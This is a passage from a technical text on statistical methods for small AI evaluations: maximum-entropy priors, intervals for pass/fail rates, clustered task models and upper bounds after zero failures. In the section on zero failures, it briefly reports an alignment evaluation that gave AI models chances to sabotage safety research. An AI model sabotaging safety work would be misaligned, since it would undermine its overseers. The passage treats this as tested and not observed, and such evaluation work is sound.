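Xiao, Su and colleagues at Tencent's Hunyuan group (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, apply the maximum-entropy principle to tests of a few dozen questions. They wanted to place a new language model in a ranking of known ones. They chose six OpenAI models as anchors, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1, and ran each ten times on 50 questions. The anchors, whose overall success rates ranged from 14% to 82%, divide the ability scale into seven intervals, and the method calculates the probability that the new model belongs in each.

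The method uses maximum entropy twice. First, it sets a uniform prior on ability, so each interval's prior probability is proportional to its width. On a scale from 0 to 100%, the interval below the weakest anchor starts with 14% and the one above the strongest with 18%. Second, it treats ability as uniform within each interval and takes the chance of answering a question correctly as the average of the two neighbouring anchors' success rates. Taking the average also assumes that the success rate is linear in ability, which does not follow from maximum entropy.

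With all 50 questions, the method placed DeepSeek-R1 between o3-mini-high and o1. With 20 questions it gave the same placement with less certainty, and with ten or fewer the most probable interval had a probability below 50%. Four other models showed a similar pattern, and their most probable intervals had probabilities of at least 65% at 20 questions. Xiao and colleagues also report that three models with average scores near 60% and overlapping error ranges were hard to separate by the usual summary, but that their method ranked Llama-4-Maverick below the other two.

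The experiment had no independent ranking to check the sharper answer against, so it did not show that the answer was an improvement. The smaller tests were always the first 5, 10, 20 or 30 questions from one list, so the stability at 20 comes from a single sequence rather than repeated draws. The team had also selected the questions to distinguish between models, which helps with ranking but means the scores do not estimate success on any natural population of tasks.

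Some of the sharpness comes from how the method estimates and uses the anchors' success rates. When an anchor answered a question correctly in all ten trials, the method sets its success rate to 99%, whereas a uniform prior would give 92%. If two neighbouring anchors both have perfect records on a question, one failure by the new model makes the interval between them 100 times less likely under the method, but only 12 times less likely under the uniform prior. The method also treats the anchors' rates as known, although each is based on ten trials.

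The version for repeated trials has a different problem. It averages the likelihoods at the two anchors' solve rates, but a uniform distribution requires averaging over every rate between them. Suppose one anchor solves a question 20% of the time, its neighbour solves it 80% of the time, and the new model solves it in 5 of 10 trials. The method gives a likelihood of 0.026, while averaging over the full range gives 0.148. On a single question, a model that lies between two anchors can therefore look more than five times less likely to be there than it should.

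Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that related questions may violate the independence assumption, that right-or-wrong scoring doesn't suit open-ended answers, and that the anchors will need updating. Updating the anchors has become pressing because most of the strongest current models would presumably rank above o1, where the method cannot distinguish them.

### Dependence on the base measure

The examples so far use a uniform base measure, but the maximum-entropy principle doesn't require one. If costs are at least 1 and average 10, switching to a base measure that is uniform in log x raises the 99.9% quantile from 63 to 124. The same switch leaves the Pareto distribution unchanged, because the multiplier on its log x constraint adjusts to offset the new base measure. For the success rate with a prior mean of 0.1, using the Beta(½, ½) shape as the base measure moves the posterior peak from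 0.16 to 0.18.

With no constraints, the method returns the base measure. Kass and Wasserman therefore call the solution rather circular, since choosing a base measure is almost as hard as choosing a prior. Jaynes agreed that continuous quantities need a further principle and looked for one in symmetry. For example, if it should not matter whether costs are recorded in pounds or dollars, the base measure must be uniform in log x. However, a fixed minimum cost of 1 breaks that symmetry, and many evaluation problems have no clear symmetry.

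He was more confident about finite lists of outcomes, where he thought maximum entropy might be the final answer. But the same difficulty appears there when someone divides the outcomes differently. Kass and Wasserman describe a die whose roller also notes whether the visible side faces add up to less than, the same as or more than the top face. There are 14 such outcomes, and giving each a probability of 1/14 no longer gives each top face 1/6. In a grading rubric, "harmful" and "harmless" start at one half each, but splitting "harmful" into four grades raises its total probability to four fifths. Shackel and Rowbottom, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, examine a classic puzzle about the length of a random chord of a circle, where different ways of drawing the chord "at random" give different answers. They similarly conclude that maximum entropy solves it no better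 than the older rule of treating all cases as equally likely.

One defence of the principle is to claim less for the resulting distribution. Grunwald (2000), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, interprets the principle as a game and distinguishes different ways of using the distribution, which he says avoids the problem in many cases. In the exponential example, suppose a forecaster is penalized −log p(x) for each cost *x* that occurs. Under the shifted exponential, the average penalty is log 9 + (mean − 1)/9, or about 3.2, for every true distribution with a mean of 10, so no opponent who respects that constraint can make the forecaster do worse on average. I find no comparable guarantee for the 99.9% quantile in this argument, since the opponent can choose the Pareto.

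### Conflict with conditioning

Bayes' theorem already provides a rule for updating on new information, and maximum entropy sometimes gives a different result. Kass and Wasserman report an example from the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld. If we know only that a die's average roll is 3.5, maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. If we then learn that a roll was odd, conditioning gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each. Adding "the number is odd" as a second constraint and maximizing entropy again gives them 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47, because the average still has to be 3.5.

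The answer to this case is fairly simple. The average of 3.5 described the die before anyone knew the number was odd. Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony had raised a harder objection in 1971, which a severity scale with grades 1, 2 and 3 can illustrate. With no information, maximum entropy gives each grade a probability of one third. Suppose an evaluator expects to learn tomorrow that the average grade is either 1.5 or 2.5. In both cases, maximum entropy will then give grade 2 a probability of 0.27. The evaluator therefore assigns grade 2 a probability of 0.33 today while knowing that it will be 0.27 tomorrow. The evaluator can avoid this mismatch only by being certain already that the average will be 2, since any other average puts grade 2 below one third.

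Tribus and Motroni (1972), in *Comments on the paper "Jaynes's maximum entropy prescription and probability theory"*, replied that the result shows consistency with Bayes' theorem, not a contradiction. Friedman (1973), in *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, rejected that defence and said the difficulty verges on inconsistency. In ordinary use, an evaluator can avoid the clash by using maximum entropy once, to set the prior from background facts, and Bayes' theorem for all the measurements that follow, as Jaynes does in an example about impurities in a crystal. This doesn't answer Friedman and Shimony, because an evaluator can still learn an average after setting the prior.

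### Constraints taken from the same sample

The formula treats each Fₖ as known. If the evaluator calculates Fₖ from the ten results under study, the resulting distribution doesn't account for sampling error, however wide it is. With a mean constraint, the method is then equivalent to fitting an exponential distribution by maximum likelihood.

The invented incident log from earlier has a mean cost of £30,000. With a minimum cost of £1,000, the exponential distribution with that mean has a 99.9% quantile of £201,000, which is less than the £240,000 incident already in the log. Without that incident, the quantile would be £40,000. Fixing the mean logarithm instead of the mean gives a quantile of £1.4 billion with the incident and £104 million without it. These two distributions have tail exponents below 1, so their mean cost is infinite.

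A better procedure is to use maximum entropy to choose the shape of the model, then put a prior on its unknown parameter and update that prior with the ten costs. The posterior then includes the sampling error again. The evaluator still has to choose between an exponential and a power law, and should revise that choice if the data contradict it. Jaynes regarded a persistent mismatch between prediction and observation as a clue that the analysis had left out a constraint.

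Using a sample to set the prior mean for a success rate and then updating on the same sample counts the data twice. The constraint on the mean has to come from information other than that sample.

### When to use maximum entropy

For a pass/fail rate with no outside information, the reference prior is better, because maximum entropy would only return the base measure. A hunch that the rate is around 0.1 doesn't change this, but an evaluator who wants to use it can publish it as a subjective prior, which is more honest than putting it through the maximum-entropy formula.

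Maximum entropy is more useful when the evaluator has a documented fact from outside the sample and can state exactly what it constrains. Examples include a contract that caps liability and an average from a large set of earlier incidents, if the new incidents are comparable. The evaluator can then use the reference prior as the base measure and apply the constraint to it, as in the calculation that gave a peak of 0.18. Arnold Zellner's maximal data information prior is a different hybrid that adds the average information in the data model to the entropy of the prior. Some analysts also use maximum-entropy priors when a test has produced no failures.

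Maximum entropy can also suggest a data model, which a reference prior cannot do because deriving one requires a data model in the first place. For severities, the evaluator should choose the constraint based on the tail it produces and compare at least one alternative. Whether maximum entropy is used for the prior or the data model, the evaluator should publish the results without and with the constraint side by side. Readers who see both 0.30 and 0.16 can judge whether a belief about earlier models should have that much influence.

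## Summarising pass/fail results from tens of trials

An evaluator who reports 3 successes in 10 attempts should give an interval with the 30%, but many evaluators publish no measure of uncertainty. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. There are several ways to calculate an interval, and some perform badly in small samples.

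### Five intervals for 3 of 10

The normal approximation is the formula given earlier, the observed share p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For a result of 3 out of 10, the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 0.145.

The Wilson interval replaces that standard error with the one that each candidate rate θ would produce. It keeps every θ for which

|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ. With z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

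[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

which for 3 of 10 is (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. For three successes in ten trials, the lower end of the 95% interval is the success rate at which the probability of three or more successes is 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which the probability of three or fewer is 2.5%. These ends equal the 2.5% point of a Beta(3, 8) distribution and the 97.5% point of a Beta(4, 7) distribution.

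A Bayesian credible interval takes both ends from a single posterior. The uniform prior gives the posterior Beta(4, 8). The reference prior derived earlier, Beta(½, ½), gives Beta(3.5, 7.5), whose parameters are halfway between those of the two Clopper–Pearson distributions.

| Method | 95% interval for 3 of 10 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.02 to 0.58 |
| Wilson | 0.11 to 0.60 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.07 to 0.65 |
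| Uniform prior | 0.11 to 0.61 |
| Beta(½, ½) prior | 0.09 to 0.61 |

All five intervals are wide, and the choice between them hardly matters for this result, but it matters much more when the observed success rate is near 0 or 1. After 0 successes in 10, the normal formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0 to 0, even though ten failures don't prove that success is impossible. The Wilson interval for the same data runs from 0 to 0.28. After 1 success in 10, the normal formula gives −0.09 to 0.29, which includes impossible negative success rates. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in published results from a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15.

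### Coverage at fixed rates

Ten attempts can produce only eleven pass counts, so we can calculate an interval method's coverage exactly. For a given true pass rate, we add up the probabilities of the counts whose interval contains that rate.

| Method, ten attempts | True rate 2% | 5% | 22% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 18% | 40% | 91% | 84% |
| Wilson | 98% | 91% | 95% | 92% |
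| Clopper–Pearson | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Uniform prior | 82% | 91% | 95% | 92% |
| Beta(½, ½) prior | 98% | 99% | 87% | 92% |

At a true rate of 2%, 82% of sets of ten attempts contain no success, and the normal interval then excludes the true rate. Coverage also varies for the other methods, because it jumps whenever the true rate crosses the end of one of the eleven intervals. A rate of 22% is just outside the Beta(½, ½) intervals for both 0 of 10 and 5 of 10, so coverage dips there. The Wilson interval's coverage similarly drops to 84% at a rate of 1.7%. Only Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every rate, and its intervals are wider as a result.

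### What the simulations tested

Bowyer and colleagues measured average coverage instead. They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). They repeated this with five random seeds. The normal interval's coverage of 92.5% at 100 items comes from this experiment. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior stayed close to the intended level at every size.

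Most of the normal interval's shortfall in coverage at 100 items comes from datasets with no successes or no failures, where the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. If the true rate is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, every count from 0 to n is equally likely, so these datasets make up 2 of 101. With ten attempts, they make up 2 of 11, so the interval's average coverage cannot exceed 82%.

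The design favours the Bayesian method. When θ comes from the same prior that the analyst uses, a 95% credible interval contains θ in exactly 95% of datasets on average, whatever the sample size. The good result therefore follows from the algebra and does not show how well the intervals perform when the prior is wrong.

In separate tests, Bowyer and colleagues kept the uniform prior for the analysis but drew true rates from Beta(10, 10), which centres on 50%, and from Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100), which concentrate near 83% and 17%. They also simulated 3,000 datasets at each of three fixed rates: 50%, 80% and 95%. With the three beta distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this cautious error shrank as the sample size grew. None of these tests covered true rates near 2%, where the uniform prior does poorly with ten attempts.

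Arawjo's simulations, which accompany evalstats, a software package that chooses an interval automatically, come closer to it. They use twelve fixed rates between 2% and 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and sample size. On average, coverage was 83% for the normal interval, 95% for Wilson, 96% for Beta(½, ½) and 98% for Clopper–Pearson. In the worst setting, it was 17%, 91%, 89% and 95%, respectively. Coverage can be lower at other rates. In the exact calculations for ten attempts, it falls to 84% for Wilson at a true rate of 1.7% and to 87% for Beta(½, ½) at 22%.

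Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark score as the true value. With 15 items, the normal interval contained that score 85% of the time and the Wilson interval 96%. The package uses Wilson for pass/fail data. The Beta(½, ½) interval performed about as well, and Arawjo chose Wilson over it only to keep the package's methods frequentist.

Based on the simulations, Arawjo also warns strongly against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. A bootstrap resamples the observed results with replacement many times and takes the middle 95% of the resampled averages. It cannot produce an outcome that the sample lacks, so after 0 of 10, every resample is also 0 of 10. After 3 of 10, the interval runs from 0 to 0.6, which includes a rate of zero even though the model has succeeded three times. The bootstrap's average coverage in the simulations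 was 83%, no better than the normal formula's.

Evalstats prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would print none for AISI's ten attempts. Arawjo calls the cut-off loosely informed by the simulations, which found that around that size it was hardest to control false positives without losing the power to detect real differences. That is a good reason to be careful about declaring one model better than another, but a weaker reason to withhold an interval for a single rate, since a reader who sees only 30% knows less than one who also sees the interval of 11% to 60%.

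### Comparing two sets of attempts

AISI's newer checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the April checkpoint completed it in 3 of 10. To compare two success rates, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing a rate from each posterior many times and counting how often one exceeds the other. With uniform priors, the posteriors here are Beta(7, 5) for the newer checkpoint and Beta(4, 8) for the April one, which gives a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate. The 95% interval for the difference, using the normal approximation, runs from −0.12 to 0.72.

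Some evaluators compare two models by checking whether their separate intervals overlap. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) advises against declaring a winner when they do. This rule is much stricter than it looks, because when two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the estimates are 2.8 standard errors of the difference apart and the probability that the ranking is right is about 99.7%. The paper also gives a formula for that probability, which is more useful than the overlap rule because readers can set their own threshold.

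When two models attempt the same questions, the evaluator should compare them question by question, because difficult questions tend to lower both scores. Bowyer and colleagues provide a Bayesian model for this paired comparison. Arawjo found that an older frequentist interval, by Bonett and Price, had better worst-case coverage (92% versus 89%) and fewer false positives.

### Ten tasks run ten times

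Every method so far assumes that attempts are independent and share one success rate. Many evaluations instead run each of several tasks repeatedly. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks ten times each, and succeeds 10, 10, 9, 8, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0 times. That is 40 successes in 100 runs, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.31 to 0.50.

That interval is not a reliable guide to how the model would do on other tasks of this kind. Repeating the tasks has made it clear that the model can do four of them and mostly can't do the other six, but the sample is still only ten tasks. If the evaluator had chosen ten different tasks, the score might easily have been 20% or 60%.

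A clustered model makes this precise. Each task *t* has its own success rate θₜ, and these rates follow a beta distribution across tasks:

θₜ ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

Here θ is the average success rate over all tasks of the kind, and *d* controls how similar the tasks are. The variance of θₜ is θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1), so two runs of the same task have a correlation of ρ = 1/(d + 1). Statisticians call ρ the intraclass correlation. For *T* tasks with *m* runs each, the variance of the overall average is

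θ(1 − θ)/(Tm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The usual formula understates the variance by the factor in square brackets. Dividing the number of runs by this factor gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

Arawjo measured ρ for six models on nine benchmarks, with five runs per question, and found a median of about 0.75. At that value, running ten tasks ten times each gives as much information as 12.9 independent runs. Running each task 100 times would raise this only to 13.3. Spreading the original 100 runs over 20 tasks would raise it to 25, and running 100 tasks once each would raise it to 100.

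The simplest fix is to average the scores within each task and treat the ten averages as the data. The standard error of their mean is 0.145, and the t multiplier for ten observations is 2.26, so the interval is 0.07 to 0.73. A more common method adjusts the usual standard error for correlation within tasks but keeps the multiplier of 1.96, which gives 0.13 to 0.67. Bowyer and colleagues tested this clustered standard error on simulated data and found that the resulting intervals had too little coverage when there was little data.

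A Bayesian version of the clustered model did reach the right coverage. It gives θ a uniform prior and *d* a Gamma(1, 1) prior (an exponential distribution with mean 1). The method draws 10,000 pairs of θ and *d* from the prior and weights each pair by the probability of the observed counts under that pair. It then resamples the pairs according to those weights and takes the interval from the resampled values of θ. For the ten invented tasks, the interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.65.

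### Accuracy on these tasks or on tasks like them

The interval of 0.31 to 0.50 is too narrow for new tasks and too wide for the ten tasks themselves. If the report concerns only those ten, the differences between them are not a source of error, and the only uncertainty comes from variation between runs of the same task. Most of these tasks gave nearly the same result every time, so the normal interval based on that variation alone is 0.35 to 0.45.

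NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider population of questions. The usual standard error, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalised accuracy but produces intervals that are far too wide for benchmark accuracy. In NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the agency's statistical guidance, some pairs of real models differed significantly on the fixed benchmark but not across the wider population of questions.

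NIST evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks and recommends generalised linear mixed models for estimating generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. These models express the log-odds of success as a sum of terms, such as the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and treat the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. Their intervals for generalised accuracy were narrower than those from simple averages. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, including the shape of the difficulty distribution. There are some ways to check these assumptions, but ten tasks are too few to test them well.

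The mixed models also separate variation between questions from variation between repeated runs of the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and the other about logical fallacies. Results on the table task varied more between questions, and less between runs of the same question, than results on the fallacy task. An evaluator with money for more testing should therefore spend it on new questions for the table task, while repeated runs would help more on the fallacy task.

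Hariri and colleagues concentrate on the fixed set of questions. They want to replace Pass@k, a popular score that estimates the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. Their method gives each question its own Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta distribution to several categories and so also covers graded rubrics. For pass/fail results and a uniform prior, a question with *s* successes in *N* runs has a posterior mean of q = (s + 1)/(N + 2). The overall score is the average of *q* over *M* questions, and its variance is

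σ² = Σ q(1 − q) / [M²(N + 3)]

For the ten invented tasks, this gives a score of 0.417 and an interval of 0.36 to 0.47. Unlike the normal formula, it allows for some uncertainty about tasks that the model always or never solved.

| Calculation for the ten invented tasks | Target | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, 100 runs treated as independent | Neither | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| Normal, variation within tasks only | These ten tasks | 0.35 to 0.45 |
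| Dirichlet prior for each task | These ten tasks | 0.36 to 0.47 |
| Ten task averages, t multiplier | Similar tasks | 0.07 to 0.73 |
| Clustered Bayesian model | Similar tasks | about 0.2 to 0.65 |

Hariri and colleagues ran 11 models 80 times on each of four sets of competition mathematics problems. They then measured how many runs a method needs before its ranking permanently matches the ranking from all 80. On one set, their method needed about 27 runs on average and Pass@k needed about 49. On another, their method needed 44 and Pass@k needed 70. The reference ranking comes from their own method, which weakens the comparison, but they found the same advantage in simulations with known success rates. They also prove that with a uniform prior, their method always gives the same ranking as average accuracy. The faster convergence therefore supports using average accuracy instead of Pass@k,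 and the prior contributes only the uncertainty estimate.

The score itself needs more care than the ranking. Giving each question its own uniform prior amounts to a strong belief that the average over many questions is close to 50%. If a model answers 5 of 100 questions correctly, with one run each, the formulas give a score of 0.35 and an interval of 0.30 to 0.40, far above the observed accuracy of 5%. Hariri and colleagues show how to convert the score and its standard deviation back to the scale of average accuracy, and evaluators should always do this before publishing the score itself. For the ten invented tasks, the converted interval is 0.33 to 0.47. For the 100 questions run once, the conversion restores the 5% but gives an interval that extends below zero. A Wilson interval is better there, and gives 0.02 to 0.11 for generalised accuracy. It is valid because single runs of independently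 chosen questions are independent attempts.

### The prior on the spread between tasks

A clustered model needs a prior for how much tasks differ, and a poor choice can ruin the analysis. On the log-odds scale, the usual model is

log(θₜ/(1 − θₜ)) = μ + uₜ, where uₜ ~ Normal(0, τ²)

If τ is 0, all tasks have the same success rate. If μ is 0 and τ is 1, 95% of tasks have rates between 12% and 88%.

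The prior 1/τ is the same as the 1/τ² prior on the variance described earlier, and it gives a posterior with infinite mass here too. This form of prior works for the spread of observed scores because scores that differ rule out a spread of zero. But nobody observes task success rates directly, and even counts as uneven as 10 and 0 could, with a tiny probability, come from tasks with identical rates. The likelihood therefore approaches a positive number L₀ as τ approaches zero, and the posterior near zero behaves like L₀/τ. The area under that curve between a small cut-off δ and a larger value ε is L₀ × log(ε/δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks, by about 2.3 × L₀ for each tenfold reduction.

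Taken literally, this posterior says that tasks do not differ at all, which would return the evaluator to the interval for 100 independent runs.

The flat prior on τ that Berger and colleagues recommend removes the problem at zero, but pass/fail data can create another at large τ. As τ grows, the statistical model places more tasks' success rates near 0 or 1. A task that the AI model always or never solved is consistent with this, and its contribution to the likelihood approaches one half. Only tasks with mixed results are evidence against a very large τ, and each contributes a factor that falls like 1/τ. With a finite prior on μ, the posterior has infinite mass unless at least two tasks have mixed results.

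A prior with finite mass avoids both problems. One option is a half-normal distribution for τ with a scale of 2, which puts 95% of its probability below 3.9. If τ were 3.9 and μ were 0, more than half of all tasks would have success rates below 10% or above 90%, so the prior allows for very uneven tasks without favouring infinite spread.

The Gamma(1, 1) prior that Bowyer and colleagues use for *d* is finite, but it gives a probability of only about 1 in 8,000 to an intraclass correlation ρ below 0.1. That suits repeated runs of the same task, where correlations are high, but results on different reading questions about the same passage may be much less correlated. Their ablations changed how the simulation drew θ but not how it drew *d*, so the good coverage doesn't show how the method performs when clustering is weak. A uniform prior on ρ is an easy alternative. With only ten tasks, the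 evaluator should try two priors for the spread and report both intervals if they differ noticeably.

In the log-odds model, converting μ back to a probability gives the success rate on a typical task, but a headline success rate should be the average over tasks. If μ is −2 and τ is 2, the typical task has a success rate of 12%, but the average is 22% because a minority of easy tasks raises it.

### Clustered models in use

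AISI has built these ideas into a software package. AISI's *HiBayES* describes Bayesian multilevel models for evaluations in which several AI models attempt the same tasks, with runs grouped by task and tasks grouped by domain. AISI developed the package partly because solving one complex task can cost hundreds of dollars in tokens, which keeps samples small.

AISI tried the package on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI agents. AI models either always or never solved many of the tasks. A beta-binomial model, which lets success rates vary as in the clustered model above, fitted the data better than a binomial model with the same explanatory factors, judged by how well each was estimated to predict new data. This is good evidence that an ordinary binomial interval would have been wrong for these results, but it does not test coverage, which would need simulated data with known success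 rates.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews using a logistic mixed model with a random term for each scientific paper. The top-rated human reviewer beat GPT-5.2 on correctness with a p-value of 0.046 in a simple paired comparison and below 0.001 in the mixed model. The study attributes the difference to the mixed model's greater statistical power. That may be right, but the model lets papers differ only in their overall level. If a reviewer's advantage also varies from paper to paper, the model treats comments on the same paper as more independent than they are, and its p-value is too small.

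A beta distribution may be too simple for a benchmark that mixes several kinds of task. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) replaces it with a mixture of beta distributions. The mixture's estimates from five trials per task were close to reference estimates from 80 trials per task. This suggests that evaluators can often use few repeats if they model all the tasks together. However, a mixture has more parameters than a single beta distribution, so it needs more tasks.

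### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the evaluator wants to claim.

- For the success rate on one task with independent attempts, report the counts and a 95% interval from the Beta(½, ½) prior. Its posterior also supplies predictions. If readers expect a confidence interval, use Wilson. Use Clopper–Pearson if a rule or contract requires at least 95% coverage at every possible rate.
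- For many independently chosen tasks with one run each, the same intervals apply to generalised accuracy.
- For accuracy on a fixed set of tasks with repeated runs, use the Dirichlet method, converted back to the scale of average accuracy. State that the interval does not extend to other tasks.
- For accuracy on similar tasks, with repeated runs or questions in groups, use a clustered model with a finite prior on the spread. If that is impractical, calculate one average per task and use the t multiplier. With fewer than about five tasks, report each one separately and make no general claim.

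When all trials fail or all succeed, a two-sided interval is a poor summary, whatever the method. For example, the uniform-prior interval after 0 successes in 10 trials starts at 0.2%, so it excludes lower true rates.

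## Reporting when no failure was observed

Many safety tests find no failures. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four AI models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and gave them opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no sabotage. Zero failures in ten thousand runs is much stronger evidence of a low failure rate than zero in ten, but their executive summary doesn't give the number of runs, so a reader can't work out from it how low the sabotage rate is likely to be.

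In what follows, θ is the failure rate per run, and the main example is 300 independent runs with no failure.

### The rule of three

The probability of no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − θ)ⁿ. To find an upper bound, we look for the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − θ) = −2.996. For small θ, log(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so

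θ ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For 300 runs it gives 1%, and the exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is 0.99%. This exact value is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. The two-sided 95% interval ends at 1.22% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at that end. The approximation is rougher with few runs. For 20 runs it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts from an assumed harm rate and calculates how often a model with that rate would pass. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would complete the whole set without a failure 59% of the time. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

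### The bound under each default prior

A Beta(a, b) prior becomes Beta(a, b + n) after *n* clean runs. With the uniform prior, the posterior probability that θ exceeds *u* is (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹. This is the Clopper–Pearson formula with one extra clean run, so the two upper bounds on θ are almost the same.

The Beta(½, ½) prior has a spike at zero, and n runs without a failure leave that spike in place and remove most of the probability elsewhere. The resulting upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.9/n.

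The third common default is the Haldane prior, θ⁻¹(1 − θ)⁻¹, which appeared earlier as the flat prior on log-odds. After 300 clean runs, the posterior would be proportional to θ⁻¹(1 − θ)²⁹⁹. This has infinite mass near zero, as lab B's prior did with no successes, so it gives no bound. *Application of Bayesian probability theory to the measurement of binomial data*, written for particle physicists, objects that someone who uses this prior after seeing no events will never claim that an event could occur.

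| Method | 95% upper bound after 0 of 300 | Chance that the next run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.99% | not defined |
| Uniform prior | 0.99% | 1 in 302 |
| Beta(½, ½) prior | 0.64% | 1 in 602 |
| Haldane prior | none | none |

Each of the three priors could be called neutral because, as *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) points out, each is flat on a different scale. But the reference prior, which is meant to let the data dominate, is less cautious here than the uniform prior. An evaluator claiming a failure rate below 1% needs 299 clean runs with Clopper–Pearson but only 191 with the reference prior, Beta(½, ½).

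The Beta(½, ½) upper bound is tighter but has lower coverage. If the true failure rate is 0.65%, 14% of 300-run tests show no failures, and the bound falls below the true rate in all of them. Its coverage at that rate is therefore 86%.

### A million further runs

Suppose the developer now expects a million runs in deployment and wants to know the chance that none of them fails. For a given θ, the probability of no failure in *m* further runs is (1 − θ)ᵐ. With the uniform prior, the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ, so the average over the posterior is

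∫ (1 − θ)ᵐ (n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ dθ = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With a Beta(½, ½) prior, the posterior is proportional to θ^(−½)(1 − θ)^(n−½). For large *n*, the area under that curve is close to √(π/n). After *m* more runs without a failure, the area would be close to √(π/(n + m)). The predictive probability of those *m* failure-free runs is the second area divided by the first, which is about √(n/(n + m)).

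| Further runs | No failure, uniform prior | No failure, Beta(½, ½) prior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 71% | 1.4 |
| 3,000 | 9.1% | 30% | 3.3 |
| 30,000 | 1.0% | 10% | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 1.7% | 58 |

The two upper bounds differ by a factor of 1.6, but the predictions for a million runs differ by a factor of 58, entirely because of the choice of prior. A million clean runs are likely only if θ is around one in a million or lower, and 300 runs can't distinguish such a rate from one a hundred times higher, since a model that fails once in 10,000 runs would pass the test 97% of the time. Kaur makes a similar point with likelihood ratios. A clean result on 520 prompts favours a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by nearly 14 to 1, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

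A different prior can make a million runs without a failure look almost certain. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) explains that the uniform prior gives zero probability to the hypothesis that failures never happen, and no amount of clean data can raise it. Harold Jeffreys disliked this result and proposed reserving some prior probability for failure rates of exactly 0 and exactly 1. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) works through the version that reserves a quarter for each. After n clean runs, the probability that no failure ever occurs is then (n + 1)/(n + 3), or 99.3% for n = 300. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) finds Jeffreys's discussion of how much to reserve not entirely convincing.

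A failure rate of exactly zero is hard to defend for a language model that picks its words at random and rarely gives any word a probability of zero, though it might make sense for a fixed program that either contains a fault or doesn't.

### The case for each default

Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen compared default priors for zero counts in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (2008). *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009) favoured the uniform (Bayes–Laplace) prior. Among the common default priors, only the uniform prior and Zellner's, which is nearly flat close to zero, agree with the rule of three.

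Tuyl and colleagues also point out that the 3 in the rule of three is an upper limit on the average number of failures in a second test of the same size. Some people misuse it as a limit on the actual number, which varies around that average. With the uniform prior and a large *n*, the chance of no failure in the second test is a half, the chance of exactly one is a quarter, and each further failure halves the chance again. The probability of three or fewer failures is therefore 93.75%. Four is the smallest limit that reaches 95%, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four". With a Beta(½, ½) prior, the limit would be two.

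The uniform prior gives nearly the same bound as a method with guaranteed coverage, but this does not show that failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The prior assigns only a 1% probability to rates below 1%, which is odd for a failure that the developer has trained the model to avoid.

The argument for Beta(½, ½) is the general one for reference priors, which *A Bayesian test for excess zeros in a zero-inflated power series distribution* (2008) summarises as updating the prior as much as possible on average. That average covers every result the test could have produced, so it does not guarantee caution after a zero count. Beta(½, ½) does give more weight to low rates than a uniform prior does, with 6.4% of its probability below 1%. This is more realistic for rare failures, but only by coincidence, because the derivation of the prior uses no facts about failures.

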